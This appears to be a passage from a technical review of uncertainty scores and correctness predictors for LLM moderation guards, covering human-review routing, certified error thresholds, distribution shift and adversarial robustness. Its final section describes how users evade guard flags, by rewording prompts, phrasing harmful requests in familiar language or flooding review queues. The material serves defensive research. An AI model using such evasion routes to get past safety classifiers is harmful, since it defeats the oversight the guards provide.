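*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) studies when to send moderation decisions to people. A small regression model estimates the chance that a language model's verdict is correct, using the verdict's token probabilities, the language model's stated confidence, and whether the language model answered that it could not decide. Verdicts with a low estimate go to a reviewer. Based on reviewers' wages and the business lost to errors, the paper estimates that a review costs about 0.64 times as much as an undetected error. If reviewers are always right, a review at that ratio saves money only when the verdict has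 more than a 64% chance of being wrong.

The next table applies this to GPT-4o mini on the OpenAI Moderation dataset, where the model gave 150 wrong verdicts on the test set. The numbers of errors caught are calculated from the published F1 scores. The costs include every review and every missed error once.

| Rule | Reviews | Errors caught | Share of reviews that caught an error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
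| Trust every verdict | 0 | 0 | – | $127 |
| Review if the top two probabilities are close | 331 | 117 | 35% | about $207 |
| Review if the regression model's estimate is low | 148 | 105 | 71% | about $118 |

The regression model is clearly better than the simple rule, but it saves little compared with trusting every verdict without review. The simple rule costs more than having no reviews. Bachar and colleagues report much lower costs, $132 for the simple rule and $38 for the regression model, because their formula subtracts the cost of each caught error from a total that never included it. On a set of videos in twelve languages, the regression model was no cheaper than the simple rule for three of the nine language models.

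Reviews are easier to justify where errors do more harm. In the base-rate example, if the guard misjudges 30% of unfamiliar prompts and we ignore its errors on familiar ones, catching one error takes 179 reviews with the first detector and 12 with the second. Reviewing is worthwhile only if catching one error justifies that many reviews.

Bachar and colleagues also let the language model attach a reason when it leaves a case undecided. Cases with too little evidence go to senior reviewers, and cases the policy does not cover go to the people who write it. A painkiller question could take either route. The Amharic recipe fits neither, because the gap is in the guard's training data. Low concentration could therefore justify a third route to translators and the team that collects training data.

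### Estimating whether the guard is right

Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, consider services where human review is impossible because privacy rules prevent staff from reading prompts. They trained separate models to judge a guard's verdicts from only the text and the verdict. To imitate unfamiliar traffic, they trained each model on twelve safety datasets and tested it on a thirteenth, holding out each dataset in turn.

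The three guards, from the Granite Guardian, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard families, were right on 58% to 69% of the inputs. A fine-tuned Phi-4 model predicted whether each verdict was correct, with an AUROC of 0.732 to 0.781. Its probabilities were poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error above 20% for every guard, so they are useful for ranking verdicts by how likely they are to be correct, but not for estimating a guard's accuracy.

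The best of these models let an operator keep 24% to 36% of a guard's verdicts with an error rate of at most 10%, or 38% to 52% if the limit is 15%. The rest would need a stronger model. Faulkner and colleagues calculated these shares from the test results, so the same thresholds could give higher error rates on new traffic.

GPT-5.4, given ten labelled examples, was 84% accurate at judging whether Granite Guardian's verdicts were correct. Only two verdicts are possible, so recognizing a wrong one also reveals the right one, and GPT-5.4 was in effect a better guard. This supports escalating to a stronger model, but it doesn't show that the weaker guard's own uncertainty is informative.

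A developer could add S to the inputs of a correctness model, either one of this kind or a regression like that of Bachar and colleagues. Comparing versions trained with and without S would show whether concentration helps predict correctness beyond what the ordinary probabilities provide.

### A threshold with an error guarantee

An operator may want a limit on how often the guard is wrong when it raises no flag. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a procedure that works with any uncertainty score. Adapted to a guard, it has five steps:

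1. Choose a target error rate, such as 5%, and an acceptable chance δ that the guarantee fails, also 5% for example.
2. Fix a list of M candidate thresholds before looking at any labels.
3. Run the guard on a labelled calibration set that resembles the traffic. For each threshold, count the n verdicts without a flag and the w of them that are wrong.
4. Compute an upper limit on the true error rate that holds with probability 1 − δ/M.
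5. Use the threshold that raises the fewest flags among those whose upper limit is at or below the target. If there is none, this guard and score cannot meet the target with the available data.

Dividing δ by M pays for the repeated attempts, because one of many thresholds could look good by luck. The simplest upper limit comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

w/n + √(ln(M/δ) / (2n))

The Clopper–Pearson limit uses the exact binomial distribution and is usually tighter than the Hoeffding limit. Suppose one of ten candidate thresholds leaves 1,000 verdicts without a flag, 20 of them wrong. The observed error rate is 2%, the Hoeffding limit is 7.1%, and the Clopper–Pearson limit is 3.4%, so the operator can promise an error rate of at most 5% only by using Clopper–Pearson. Strict targets need many labels. Even if none of the accepted verdicts is wrong, certifying an error rate of 1% takes 528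 of them, and 0.1% takes about 5,300.

Dong and Shinnou tested the method on question answering, with semantic entropy as the score. On CommonsenseQA, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters answered 27.1% of the questions incorrectly. For a target error rate of 10%, the Clopper–Pearson version accepted 60.8% of the answers, of which 9.0% were wrong. For a target of 5%, it accepted 39.1%, while the Hoeffding version found no valid threshold in any of 100 random splits of the data. For the weakest model, neither version could certify the 5% target.

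Their code tries every observed score as a threshold and uses δ where the theorem's proof requires δ/M. They justify this by testing thresholds in a fixed order, but that argument holds only if testing stops at the first failure, and their published algorithm continues past it. An operator who needs the theorem's guarantee should keep the division by M.

No way of setting the threshold can fix a score that ranks errors among the most certain answers. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found that Qwen3-4B gave many wrong answers with a semantic entropy of zero, the same score as many correct ones. With Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, thresholds tuned for a low error rate produced a much higher error rate on the test set. Adding a probe that predicts correctness from the model's internal representations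 brought actual error rates closer to the targets. A guard that labels unfamiliar prompts "safe" with a high S has the same problem.

Phillips and colleagues propose a check called target calibration error. The evaluator tunes the threshold for each of several target error rates, measures the actual rate on separate data, and averages the gaps between the target and actual rates. This tests the whole decision rule, whereas ordinary expected calibration error (ECE) tests only the probabilities.

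### Why the guarantee weakens under shift

The proof assumes that the calibration data and the traffic come from the same distribution, but OOD detectors exist because this is sometimes false. When it is, the false-alarm rate can be higher than expected. For jailbreak detectors with thresholds set on Dolly, Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that chance alone should rarely push the false-alarm rate above about 9%, but MTK exceeded that with all four chat models.

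Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average error rate over all unflagged prompts, and the rate for rare kinds of prompt can be much higher. If 0.1% of unflagged prompts are in Amharic and the guard gets every one wrong, the overall error rate rises by at most 0.1 percentage points. A separate guarantee for Amharic would need labelled Amharic prompts.

A change in the mix of traffic can then also push the overall error rate above its limit. Suppose the guard is wrong on 2% of unflagged familiar prompts and 30% of unflagged unfamiliar ones. If 0.1% of unflagged prompts are unfamiliar, the error rate for unflagged prompts is 2.03%. If a product launch in a new country raises that share to 15%, the error rate rises to 6.2%, above a certified target of 5%, although neither the guard nor the threshold has changed.

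The operator can watch for such changes without labels by tracking the flag rate. A sudden rise from 0.1% to 1% of traffic is a good reason to collect a new calibration set. A steady rate does not rule out a change, because unfamiliar prompts with a high S do not raise flags. To find those prompts, the operator has to label a random sample of unflagged prompts.

### Opponents who adapt to the detector

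Some users will deliberately change their prompts to get the wrong label or avoid a flag. The most detailed evidence on how evidential scores perform against such changes comes from images. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2020) tested four types of Dirichlet network on images with small changes designed to cause misclassification. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve for using differential entropy to tell correct predictions from wrong ones on CIFAR-10.

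| Size of change | Standard evidential network | Prior Network | Posterior Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.979 | 0.929 | 0.987 |
| 0.2 | 0.572 | 0.605 | 0.562 |
| 0.5 | 0.102 | 0.376 | 0.078 |
| 1.0 | 0.040 | 0.249 | 0.012 |

These figures exaggerate the damage to the uncertainty scores. The high values in the first row suggest that correct predictions are the positive class. If so, random guessing would get a score equal to the share of predictions that are correct, which also falls as the changes grow. But Kopetzki and colleagues found that the uncertainty scores did not reliably distinguish altered images from originals. In one example, the model labeled altered images of a frog "deer" or "bird" with a total concentration at least as high as for the original. The changes targeted only the label, so S failed even without an attempt to manipulate it.

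*Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* also studied changes that target the uncertainty estimate, making unfamiliar images look familiar or familiar ones look unfamiliar. Making familiar inputs look unfamiliar matters to an operator who sends flagged prompts to human reviewers, because an attacker could fill the review queue with harmless prompts. The paper's 2021 version reports that training on altered images helped only slightly, while median smoothing, which takes the median result over randomly perturbed copies of an input, helped significantly.

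Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2025), in *Quantifying Adversarial Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning using Conflict Resolution*, also use several copies of each input but measure how far they disagree. Their method, C-EDL, works on a finished evidential network:

1. Transform the input in several ways that should not change its label, and compute the concentrations for each copy.
2. Calculate a conflict score C. It rises when a class's concentration varies between copies, and when one copy supports several classes at once.
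3. Average the concentrations over the copies and multiply them all by exp(−δC), where δ is now a chosen sensitivity.

The last step lowers S but leaves the class probabilities unchanged. The table shows the share of images that each version accepted as familiar.

| Version | MNIST, familiar | MNIST test, attacked | CIFAR-10, familiar | CIFAR-10 test, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard evidential network | 96.6% | 52.2% | 67.3% | 20.0% |
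| Average over copies only | 94.9% | 16.4% | 60.5% | 2.4% |
| Average and conflict score | 94.2% | 15.5% | 54.7% | 1.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from averaging over the copies. On CIFAR-10, the conflict score removes one more percentage point of attacked images but also rejects almost six more points of familiar images.

With safety labels, the conflict score would make the method flag more borderline prompts that are familiar to the guard. If every copy of a painkiller question gives (50, 50), the copies agree perfectly, but each one supports both classes. With β and δ at 1 and λ at 0.5 (β and λ are further settings in the formula for C), S falls from 100 to 65. If every copy instead gives a clear verdict of (1, 99), S stays at almost exactly 100. The guard would also need one pass per copy, and rewording a request without changing its meaning is harder than shifting an image by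 a few pixels.

Training can address the problem more directly. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) first compared six existing methods that train on attacked images. Several made the classifier more accurate under attack but worse at rating its errors as less certain than its correct answers, so a threshold would miss more of the remaining errors. If the operator tolerated errors on 5% of accepted images, classifiers trained with three strong methods could accept only 18% to 26% of attacked CIFAR-10 images.

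Their alternative, evidential adversarial training, penalizes differences in the logarithms of the concentrations between an original image and its attacked copy. If no logarithm changes by more than 0.1, S cannot change by more than about 11%. Accuracy averaged over original and attacked images was 71.8%, compared with 70.3% for the best earlier method. A measure of errors that escape rejection fell from 7.68 to 6.52. In one set of tests, removing the penalty reduced average accuracy from 71.5% to 20.1%, so the evidential loss offers little protection by itself.

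Even with this training, the classifier still misclassified about 44% of attacked images. Sournac and colleagues also rejected images based on the entropy of the mean prediction, so their results provide little evidence about S as a separate signal.

All three defenses assume small changes to an image, but someone writing a prompt can replace every word. Tehabsim and colleagues tested text, but only with published attacks that nobody had tuned against the detectors, so a determined opponent would probably be detected less often than they report. An opponent can also avoid flags by phrasing a harmful request in familiar language. The guard has the most training data on such language, but this helps only if the operator still acts on an "unsafe" label when S is high.
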